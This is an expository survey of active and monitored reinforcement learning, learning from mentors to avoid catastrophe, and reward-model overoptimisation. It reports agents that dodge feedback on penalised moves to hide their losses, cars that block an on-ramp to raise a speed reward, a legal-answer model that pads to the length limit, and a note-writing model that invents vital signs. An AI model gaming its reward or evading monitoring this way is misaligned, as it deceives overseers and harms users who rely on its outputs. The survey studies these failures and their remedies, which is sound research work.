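In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016), an agent picks an action at each step and decides whether to observe the reward. It earns the reward either way, but observing it subtracts a fixed amount c from the agent's total. The goal is a high total rather than an accurate reward function, so the problem differs from requesting labels to correct a learned reward function.

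In the simplest case, the agent chooses repeatedly from the same few options. Its regret after n steps is

regret = expected sum of (μ* − R_t + c × Q_t).

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, R_t is the reward at step t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent observes that reward and 0 if it doesn't. In the worst case, even the best method's regret over n steps grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when observing rewards carries no penalty. Over a million steps, that is 10,000 rather than 1,000, ignoring constants.

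The difference comes from options with nearly equal average rewards. If two averages differ by Δ, the agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell which is higher. When observations carry no penalty, the agent loses only Δ each time it picks the worse option, so it loses about 1/Δ in total during the comparison. When each observation carries a penalty of c, it loses about c/Δ², which is far more if Δ is small.

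Standard exploration methods give an agent no good way to decide when to pay to observe a reward. An optimistic agent takes whichever action could plausibly be the best, so it never pays, because the same action without the fee always earns more. A greedy agent pays only if the next observation is worth its price, and it stops too early because one observation rarely changes which option looks best. Under Krueger and colleagues' rule, the agent estimates how many observations in a row it would take to change which option looks best, and pays if their total cost is small compared with the expected loss from committing now. In their simulations, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it handled different prices better.

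Some rewards aren't worth observing if doing so has any cost. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position can't improve anyone's play. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) makes the decision to incur this cost part of the agent's planning, which simulates many possible futures.

### Two coupled processes

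Feedback often takes more than a fee. The robot may have to wait for its owner, carry a device or move to a room with a sensor. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, cover all these cases by coupling two processes:

- **The environment** is an ordinary MDP with its own states, actions and rewards. For the robot, it contains the dishes, the floor and the plants.
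- **The monitor** has its own states, actions and rewards too. Its state might record whether the owner is home, an action might be to call the owner over, and a negative reward might stand for the nuisance of being called. Its next state depends on what happens in both processes.

The agent chooses an action in each process at every step. The environment always produces a reward, but the agent sees either that reward or a blank, depending on the monitor's state and action. It tries to maximise the discounted sum of both processes' rewards, including those it never sees. The monitor doesn't affect the environment's rewards, so the robot gains nothing by waiting until its owner is out to spill water.

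An agent that treats unobserved rewards as zero has a reason to avoid feedback on moves with negative rewards. In one of Parisi and colleagues' examples, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and can ask for feedback without penalty. Going from B to A gives a reward of −10, and coming back gives 2. A round trip between B and C gives 1 in one direction and −1 in the other. If the agent doesn't ask for feedback on the moves with negative rewards, it counts those rewards as zero. The round trip to A then seems to earn 2 and the one to C seems to earn 1, but the true totals are −8 and 0.

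### A grid where feedback costs 0.2

Parisi and colleagues tested five learning rules on a three-by-three grid. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal, −10 for stepping on a penalty cell, and −0.2 for asking to see the reward for a move. The best policy is to avoid the penalty cells and never ask. The table shows the total reward an agent would calculate for three routes if it counted unobserved rewards as zero, ignoring discounting.

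| Route to the goal | True total | Total with blanks counted as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid penalties, never ask | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid penalties, ask on the last move | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cross one penalty cell, ask only on the last move | −9.2 | 0.8 |

The agent gives up some reward to observe the reward at the goal, because it would otherwise count that reward as zero. It also has no reason to go around a penalty cell, since it can cross the cell without observing the penalty, which then counts as zero too.

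In a harder version, the agent has to use a button in the grid to turn monitoring on and off instead of asking, and each step with monitoring on carries a penalty of 0.2. Each rule led to the same result in all 100 runs.

| What the agent does about a blank | Asking, no penalties | Asking, with penalties | Button, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as zero | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Learns nothing from that step | Fails | Fails | Fails |
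| Keeps separate values for the two processes and maximises their sum | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Keeps separate values and puts the environment first | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Fills in the average reward it has seen for that action | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

An agent that follows the second rule learns only from visible rewards, so it never learns how to act when they are hidden, even though the rule seems cautious. The agent took a penalty to get feedback on every move, and it moved at random when the button was off.

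The last rule uses a reward model, which is a table of the average reward observed for each environment state and action. Once the agent has seen the penalty for entering a cell, it uses that figure even when the reward is hidden. Parisi and colleagues prove that this rule finds the best policy if the agent keeps exploring and three other conditions hold. The agent must be able to get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other, every environment reward must be visible in at least some circumstances, and the monitor must show either the true reward or a blank. With noisy rewards, an agent that always saw the reward learned up to twice as fast as one using this rule.

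Optimistic exploration can fail when an agent cannot always observe its rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent can see what the coins are worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that any reward it hasn't observed is as high as possible. If it collects a coin without pressing the button, it learns nothing about the coin's value, so it continues to value both coins equally and keeps taking the nearer one.

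One solution separates exploring from earning reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It heads for the least-tried one if the logarithm of the number of steps taken so far, divided by that action's count, exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, an agent that has taken a million steps explores only if it has tried some action in some state fewer than 14 times. Exploration doesn't depend on rewards, so missing rewards can't misdirect it. In tests across several environments and five kinds of monitor, with 100 runs of each, this was the only method tested that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting.

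### When some rewards are never visible

If an agent can never observe a particular reward, no method can guarantee that it will find the best policy. Suppose an agent can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which may be another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) aims for the policy that would be best if every unobservable reward had its lowest possible value. The agent therefore takes the gold, though it may be missing a treasure that it could never learn about from experience.

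At the start, the agent can't distinguish a reward that is never visible from one that is rarely visible. It will stop looking too early if it assumes the worst too soon, but will keep looking forever if it stays optimistic. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm uses two kinds of episode. In some, the agent tries to see rewards it hasn't yet seen, and gradually gives up on an action as failed attempts accumulate. In the others, it tries to earn reward and assumes the worst about any rewards it still hasn't seen.

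They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent is within ε of this cautious target in all but about

|S| × |A| × H / (ε³ × (1 − γ)⁵ × ρ)

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest probability, other than zero, of seeing a reward. A monitor that works 5% of the time therefore allows 20 times as many poor steps as one that always works, and Kazemipour and colleagues show that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The bound is very loose in other respects. With γ = 0.99, the factor involving γ is already ten billion. They accept that the theorem doesn't suggest practical settings, and tuned the algorithm by hand for each environment.

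The newer method did better than the one from *Beyond Optimism* in 43 of 48 test environments and about equally well in the other five. In one grid, telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked cut the steps it needed by 30% on average. Agents using the older method had kept walking into cells with an invisible reward of −10, because nothing corrected their random first guess about those cells' rewards. A pessimistic first guess would also have solved that problem eventually.

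A table of average rewards has no estimate for a state whose reward was never observed, but a neural network can estimate it from similar states. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) trained a robot to water plants in a room where it could see rewards only in the left half. It watered the plants in the right half just as well. They then added cacti to the right half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though they looked different to it.

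To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. Such models tend to give similar rewards for familiar plants and different rewards for unfamiliar ones. At each stage of training, they drew ten models and improved the policy using the one that gave it the lowest reward. The robot had previously watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious policy watered it about 0.8 times per episode, and watered ordinary plants slightly more often than before. It would have watered the unfamiliar plants just as rarely if they had needed water.

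### Why trial and error fails when there are traps

The agents in these experiments can learn how large the penalty is for a cell by stepping on it, but that knowledge is no use to an agent that can't recover from its first mistake. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent gets a reward of 1 per step while it stays in its starting state. One of its two actions keeps it there, and the other sends it permanently to a state where it gets a reward of 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

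Over 1,000 steps, an agent that chooses wrongly at the start has a regret of 999. If it picks each action with equal probability, its expected regret is about 500. If it favours one action, its expected regret is higher whenever that action is the trap. The first step reveals which action is safe, but the agent can use this knowledge only if it has guessed right. So for any algorithm, there is a version of this environment in which regret grows in proportion to the number of steps.

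Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps (states from which the agent can't recover), or that the agent returns to the start after each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret under these assumptions end up entering every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not when the agent is performing surgery. An agent that can't safely learn about traps by experiment needs another source of knowledge, such as a person who already knows how to avoid them.

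### Three ways to learn from a mentor

In Kosoy's model, the agent can hand any decision over to a mentor and watch what the mentor does. The mentor can be mediocre most of the time, but must never take an action that destroys long-run value and must take a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability ε in every state.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. It draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If so, the action is safe, as long as the true hypothesis is still among them. If not, the agent lets the mentor decide and learns from the result.

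Let h = 1/(1 − γ), roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. Regret grows no faster than h^(3/4), and the number of decisions handed over grows like h^(1/4). If h rises from 10,000 to 100 million, the bound on regret as a share of the maximum falls to a tenth of its previous value, while the number of decisions handed over rises only about tenfold.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption of a finite MDP. Their agent considers an infinite list of possible worlds, in which what happens next may depend on the entire history. It selects the most probable worlds until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent samples a plausible world and a plausible model of the mentor. It asks when following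 the mentor in that world would beat its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or when that estimate is zero.

The mentor's behaviour only has to be among the possibilities the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it asking the mentor falls to zero. They don't prove how fast either happens.

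Their safety result applies to any event that has never happened before, even one that the designers couldn't describe, as long as the agent's models are rich enough to detect it:

P(the agent is the first to cause the event) ≤ (1 − β)/w.

Here w is the initial probability of a twin of the true world, identical except that all rewards are zero for ever after the event. Until then, both worlds predict the same observations, so experience cannot favour the true world over the twin. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the worlds the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. A catastrophe will therefore probably not happen if the mentor would never cause one.

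The required caution can be extreme. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β above 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, because the agent would use the evidence from that period to assign the true world a much higher probability before taking over.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives rates. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities for the actions chosen over all rounds is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never sees the probabilities, and when it asks, it learns only what the mentor would do.

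They assume that similar situations call for similar actions. Specifically, in situation x, replacing the mentor's action for x with the mentor's action for another situation x′ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Even with this assumption, they first prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question falls to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. This means the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

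For example, suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, but learning which one doesn't help the agent choose in the others. With L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.0025% per round. But if the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 0.001%.

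The agent can avoid this problem if it knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from examples in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. For some classes, the situations must also not be concentrated on a few cases. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and asks for help at random times to find out which candidates agree with the mentor. It also asks whenever the current situation is not close to any earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how dangerous each mistake can be.

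After T rounds, with situations described by n numbers, the bounds are

regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and share of rounds with a question ≤ T^(−1/(4n+2)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Both fall to zero as T grows. This is a stronger guarantee than usual, because the total chance of a catastrophe beyond the mentor's own falls to zero, and not just the average per round.

### Fallible mentors, misleading similarities and slow bounds

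All three guarantees depend on how good the mentor is. A mentor with a 99.99% chance of acting safely in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds safely, and an agent with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues reply that dangerous applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the system. Rare mentor errors are a greater risk for Kosoy's agent, because it treats anything the mentor might do as safe. If the mentor enters a trap once in a thousand times, the agent could learn to do so routinely.

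Mentors may also fail to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor who watches an agent and steps in to stop it may miss a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though the mentor would never carry out that sequence. This is a reason to have the mentor choose actions instead of vetoing them.

The assumption about similar situations is harder to defend. Two camera images of a junction may differ only in the few pixels that show whether the light is red or green. Plaut and colleagues reply that distance can be measured in any representation of the situation, so the assumption only requires that a suitable one exists. Their algorithm needs only the distance to the nearest earlier case, which a detector of unusual inputs could estimate. But that detector must treat red and green lights as far apart, and the robot that watered cacti shows how a neural network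 can miss an important difference even when its inputs contain it. Plaut and colleagues also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary, since otherwise a single wrong action could be fatal and the agent would have to avoid every mistake.

The rates are a practical obstacle too. The table applies Plaut and colleagues' bounds to a million rounds, again without constants and logarithms.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Regret | Share of rounds with a question |
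|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten numbers, halving the regret takes about two million times as many rounds. The algorithm also needs a lot of computation because it updates a weight for every candidate policy. For a class with a VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) of 10, it could need around 10⁵⁶ candidates for the first row of the table.

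Kosoy's bound is no more usable. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, it guarantees nothing unless the agent plans at least 46 million steps ahead, even if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1. Cohen and Hutter's agent can be computed only with very simple sets of worlds. They hope approximations will preserve its caution, and expect any progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning to help.

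Plaut and colleagues' guarantee is also limited because it compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't penalize an action that leaves the agent alive but in a much worse position. The paper defers MDPs with irreversible actions to later work. In that setting, the agent has a single attempt and has to earn a high reward as well as survive.

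## Optimising a learned reward that is only partly right

Even when an agent can see every reward and undo every mistake, developers usually have to train it on a learned reward that is partly wrong. The harm from these errors depends less on their average size than on where they occur.

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 possible responses to a prompt. It is exact on 999 of them and overrates the other by 10, so its mean error is only 0.01. If the true rewards average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the overrated response has a true reward of 0, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.95. Yet an optimiser that maximises the learned reward will always pick the overrated response, which is no better than the average of a random choice.

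The underlying problem is distribution shift. People give feedback on one set of behaviours, and training then moves the agent towards behaviours that were rare or absent in that set, where nobody has checked the learned reward.

### When the learned reward rises and the true reward falls

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to optimise a learned reward. It draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, the overrated response appears in about 1% of samples of 10, 10% of samples of 100 and 63% of samples of 1,000. If the true rewards follow a normal distribution, the average true reward of the chosen response is about 1.5 for n = 10 and 2.3 for n = 100, but only 1.1 for n = 1,000. Optimising past the point where the true reward peaks is called overoptimisation.

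Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an early measurement of this effect. They replaced the human evaluators with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the true reward. Smaller reward models learned from its comparisons, and a language model then optimised their scores through best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the learned score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed these curves:

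best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose its form from results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

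The fall in true reward shows that the errors were not just independent, normally distributed noise. If such noise varied as much as the true reward does, half of every gain in the learned reward would be a gain in the true reward, which would therefore keep rising. A fall requires another kind of error, such as a few very large overestimates.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026) give an extreme case in *Better Call Reward*. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a hand-written score instead of a learned one. The score counted only citations, legal jargon and words. During training, it rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The near-zero figure understates the damage because the true reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one, so a model that never answers averages about the same as one that guesses.

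Accuracy fell from 50% (chance) to 7% because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The score favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit, so the model learned to use all 256 tokens and left no room for the answer line at the end. A small penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent this. Since the score ignored correctness, the experiment shows how training exploits a flaw, but not how often learned rewards have flaws this severe.

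### Repairing a reward with comparisons

One response is to optimise the reward, see which errors this exposes, and then correct them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a reward that a designer wrote. In one task, the designer rewards the average speed of cars on a highway, and self-driving cars learn to block an on-ramp so that other vehicles can't merge.

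Their algorithm, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), treats the true reward as the designer's reward plus an unknown correction g for each transition. It starts with g = 0 and repeats five steps:

1. Train a policy on the designer's reward plus g.
2. Record runs of this policy and of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers.
3. Ask an evaluator to compare pairs made up of one run from each policy.
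4. Sort all the pairs collected so far by whether the designer's original reward ranks them as the evaluator did.
5. Fit g again, using all the pairs.

The last step minimises the sum of three terms:

misfit to the comparisons + λ₁ × (squared corrections to both runs, where the original ranking was right) + λ₂ × (squared corrections to the preferred run, where the original ranking was wrong).

Suppose the designer's reward gives 12 to a run that blocks the ramp and 8 to a human-like run, but the evaluator prefers the human-like run. Adding 5 to the human-like run's reward or subtracting 5 from the blocking run's would fit this comparison equally well. The third term favours the subtraction, because it penalises changes to the run that the evaluator preferred. Raising the human-like run's reward could reward the agent for copying the reference policy's mistakes, which happened when Hatgis-Kessell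 and colleagues removed the last two terms. These terms express a guess that the designer's errors are mostly overestimates. The algorithm gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ so that the comparisons can outweigh this guess.

PBRR deals with distribution shift by collecting feedback on the optimised policy. This requires a new training run in every round. The agent also has to carry out each exploit before anyone can correct it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real highway.

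Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a variant of the algorithm, assuming that the evaluator is Boltzmann-rational and that a run's return is a weighted sum of known features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret after T rounds grows no faster than √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on average regret. The constants can be large. One is about 22,000 if returns can differ by 10, because evaluators so rarely err on differences that large.

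Because the reward is assumed to be linear in the features, every comparison provides evidence about the same short list of weights, so comparisons of some runs also determine the value of others. But the features have to include whatever the designer overlooked. If no feature records whether the ramp is blocked, no choice of weights can express the evaluator's objection.

The variant compares the current policy with the reference policy only if that is nearly as informative as comparing any two policies that could still be optimal. Finding the most informative pair is impractical with neural networks, so the version used in the experiments always compares against the reference policy, and the bound doesn't cover that version. A separate theorem guarantees that once its policy stops changing, the policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem assumes noiseless evaluators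 who judge each run by its regret, but the simulated evaluators in the experiments were noisy and judged runs by their return.

The four test tasks were highway traffic, lockdown rules in a pandemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. PBRR outperformed its reference policy in all four. Within the number of comparisons allowed, it also matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. This remained true when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

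Each result averages only three training runs. In the insulin task, performance eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had during the repair process. This suggests that the repair removed only the errors that appear in shorter training.

### Choosing which outputs to label

A developer who can collect only one round of accurate labels has to predict which errors training will exploit. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a language model trained against a cheap automated judge. Experts label a few outputs before the final training run, and the developer uses these labels to correct the judge. Developers often label typical outputs of the current model, but in the example with 1,000 responses, 100 random labels would miss the overrated response 90% of the time.

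Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the loss from training on the corrected judge:

regret ≤ C × V/(2λ)

V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining errors over the distribution from which the developer draws outputs to label. λ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the original model, and regret is measured after subtracting that penalty. The coverage factor C measures how much more likely a trained model is to produce an output than the developer is to choose it for labelling. It is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second, over all outputs and all the rewards that the developer considers possible.

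Their method, envelope sampling, minimises C. It gives each output the highest probability it would have under any possible trained model, then rescales these values to sum to 1. Suppose one possible reward would lead to a model that gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and another would lead to 20% and 80%. The highest probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, so the method draws A for 53% of the labels and B for 47%, which makes C 1.7. If the developer drew outputs from the first model instead, C would be 0.8/0.1 = 8.

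The developer has to assume that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within a chosen distance of the original judge, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge usually can't be verified. Their sampling methods also need a model already optimised against the original judge, or at least that model's probabilities. So envelope sampling can replace PBRR's repeated rounds, but it still depends on information about the outputs that optimising against the original judge would produce.

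In one experiment, a model chose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user believed. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Training on a judge that favoured agreement would raise this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels collected with envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 when drawing typical answers. The setting was unusually simple, because each question had only two possible answers and the researchers could calculate the effect of training exactly.

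A more realistic experiment used eight labelled notes to rewrite the instructions of a judge that scored medical notes. The judge gave higher scores to notes that included vital signs, so the model had an incentive to invent them.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, with labels on typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
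| After training, with envelope labels | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but training hardly improved the notes. The quality scores and the labels came from a stronger language model, not from physicians.

### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Labels and repairs may leave some errors in place, so developers also limit how far they optimise. The usual objective is

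average learned reward − λ × KL divergence from a reference policy.

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The table shows this for the example with 1,000 responses, assuming that the reference policy picks each equally often and that true rewards are normally distributed.

| Penalty weight λ | How often the policy gives the overrated response | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
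|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.6 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 93% | 9.4 | 0.07 |

With an accurate reward model, a weight of 1 would give an average true reward of about 1. The larger weight needed to guard against this model's errors loses more than half of that gain. To choose the weight well, the developer has to know how large and how common the errors are. If the model overrated the response by 20 instead of 10, a weight of 2 would no longer be enough, and the policy would give that response 95% of the time.

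The KL penalty offers limited protection against rare errors because a policy can move to a rare response without diverging much from the reference policy. If it always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 times, the divergence is only ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

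How much divergence is safe depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in average true reward from M comparisons is limited by

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

K is the limit on the KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence can't raise the bound. If p = 0.01, this happens at a K of about 7.6 with 100,000 comparisons and about 9.9 with a million. Ten times as much data therefore raises the largest possible gain by only 14%.

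In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The theory assumes that responses have independent rewards, so learning one response's reward gives no information about the others. Since nobody can measure p directly, the result is more useful for deciding how K should grow with the data than for choosing a specific value of K.

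A penalty can also prevent useful changes. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that limiting the probability of each token restricts the policy too much. They instead penalise responses whose representations in the reward model are unusual compared with those of the reference policy's responses. This works only if exploits have unusual representations in the same model that overrates them. Any penalty of this kind also keeps the agent close to the reference policy, which is a serious drawback if that policy is poor. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tasks, repairing the reward worked better than staying close to the reference policy.

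### Stopping before the true reward falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the distance between the learned and true rewards to derive when to stop optimising. This distance is an angle, a form of STARC distance, that is 0° when the two rewards rank policies identically and 180° when they rank them in opposite order.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The return is the sum of these frequencies, weighted by reward. The possible combinations of frequencies form a shape with flat sides, because no frequency can go below zero or above its maximum.

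Suppose a delivery robot decides equally often whether to deliver a parcel and whether to cross a lawn. It delivers in a fraction x of the first decisions and crosses in a fraction y of the second. The learned reward is 2x + y, but the owner dislikes the crossings, so the true reward is 2x − y. Training starts with random choices and changes the policy in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest, so x rises twice as fast as y. Once x reaches 1, only y can still rise, which lowers the true reward.

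| | x | y | Learned reward | True reward if crossing is bad (2x − y) | True reward if crossing is slightly good (2x + 0.5y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| x reaches its limit | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 2.38 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

The true reward falls only after training reaches the edge of what is possible and has to change direction. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop when

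gain in learned reward per unit of change in the policy < sin θ × size of the learned reward,

where θ is the largest angle that the true reward might be from the learned one. The size of the learned reward here is √(2² + 1²), or 2.24. The gain per unit is 2.24 at first and 1 after x reaches its limit. The angle between 2x + y and 2x − y is 53°, which gives a threshold of 1.79, so the rule stops training at the middle row.

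The designer has to know an upper limit on the angle. If the designer assumes a limit below about 27° in this example, training continues and the true reward falls. A limit that is too low can give no protection, while one that is too high only makes training stop too early. Even a correct limit can reduce the true reward achieved, as the last column shows. The rule stops at 2.38 because it has to allow for an owner who dislikes the crossings, but the owner in that column would have got 2.5 from further training.

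Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments on small simulated environments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. They therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Instead of stopping early, an agent can train against the least favourable reward that is consistent with what the designer knows. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the designer knows the correlation r between the learned and true rewards over the behaviour of a reference policy. Their method maximises a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

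improvement over the reference policy ≥ r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

Here m is the new policy's average learned reward, with the learned reward rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. It counts large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence does. The improvement is measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

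For the 1,000 responses, r is 0.95. Always giving the overrated response has a guaranteed improvement of exactly 0, which is also its true improvement. Choosing at random among the 100 highest-scoring responses, much as a quantiliser does, has a guaranteed improvement of 0.93 and a true improvement of about 1.74. The method would prefer the second policy, even though that policy has a far lower learned reward.

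The correlation does not cover behaviour that the reference policy never shows, so the guarantee excludes policies that show such behaviour. Estimating the correlation is also hard without the true reward. Liu and colleagues say that no principled way to choose r exists. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across five tasks. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those of an earlier method that penalises chi-squared divergence, and their true rewards were competitive. A version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features did even better against rewards of that form, but lost some of its advantage when the true reward used features outside that set.

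An agent that optimises for the worst-case reward function can be too cautious, because it may give up a good option to limit a loss that no policy could avoid. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore minimise the worst-case regret instead. They assume that the absolute errors in the learned rewards for all responses to a prompt sum to at most δ.

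| Policy | Average learned reward | Lowest possible true reward | Highest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A 75%, B 25% | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An agent that maximises the lowest possible reward chooses A and B equally often, because this limits the damage if A is overrated. But if A is worth 5, this policy earns 1.5 less than always choosing A. Minimising the highest possible regret leads to the second policy, which chooses A more often than B. Wang and colleagues prove that when the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, minimising regret earns at least as much true reward as maximising the lowest possible reward.

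They tested both approaches on a small language model, using a separate reward model as the true reward. The regret method reached a peak improvement of 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods and 0.79 for the method that maximises the lowest possible reward. Miao and colleagues' reward model and two ways of combining several reward models reached between 0.87 and 1.00.

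The peaks overstate how well all the methods would perform in practice, because a developer without the true reward wouldn't know when to stop. Wang and colleagues also set δ by comparing the learned reward with a stronger reward model on a small set of prompts, which requires a more accurate source of rewards for at least those prompts.

### Basing the caution on how the reward was learned

These methods need an upper bound on the error in the learned reward, but they don't include a way to find one. Skalse proposes deriving it from the learning process. Given the algorithm and the number of comparisons, a theorem would bound the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards, and Karwowski and colleagues' criterion would then determine how far an agent can safely optimise. Karwowski and colleagues add that reaching this point could be a signal to collect more feedback, which would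 combine the stopping rule with reward repair.

The missing part is a theorem that limits the angle between the learned reward and the true one. Most results on what feedback reveals about a reward assume unlimited data, but a useful limit would have to hold for the amount of data developers actually have and allow for mistakes in the behavioural model. For IRL, Skalse and Abate proved that even tiny mistakes in that model can lead to very large STARC distances unless the learner can rule out many rewards in advance. If the same holds for comparisons, the guaranteed angle might never become small enough to permit much optimisation. In the delivery example, the limit would have to fall below 27° before the rule allowed any training beyond the middle row.

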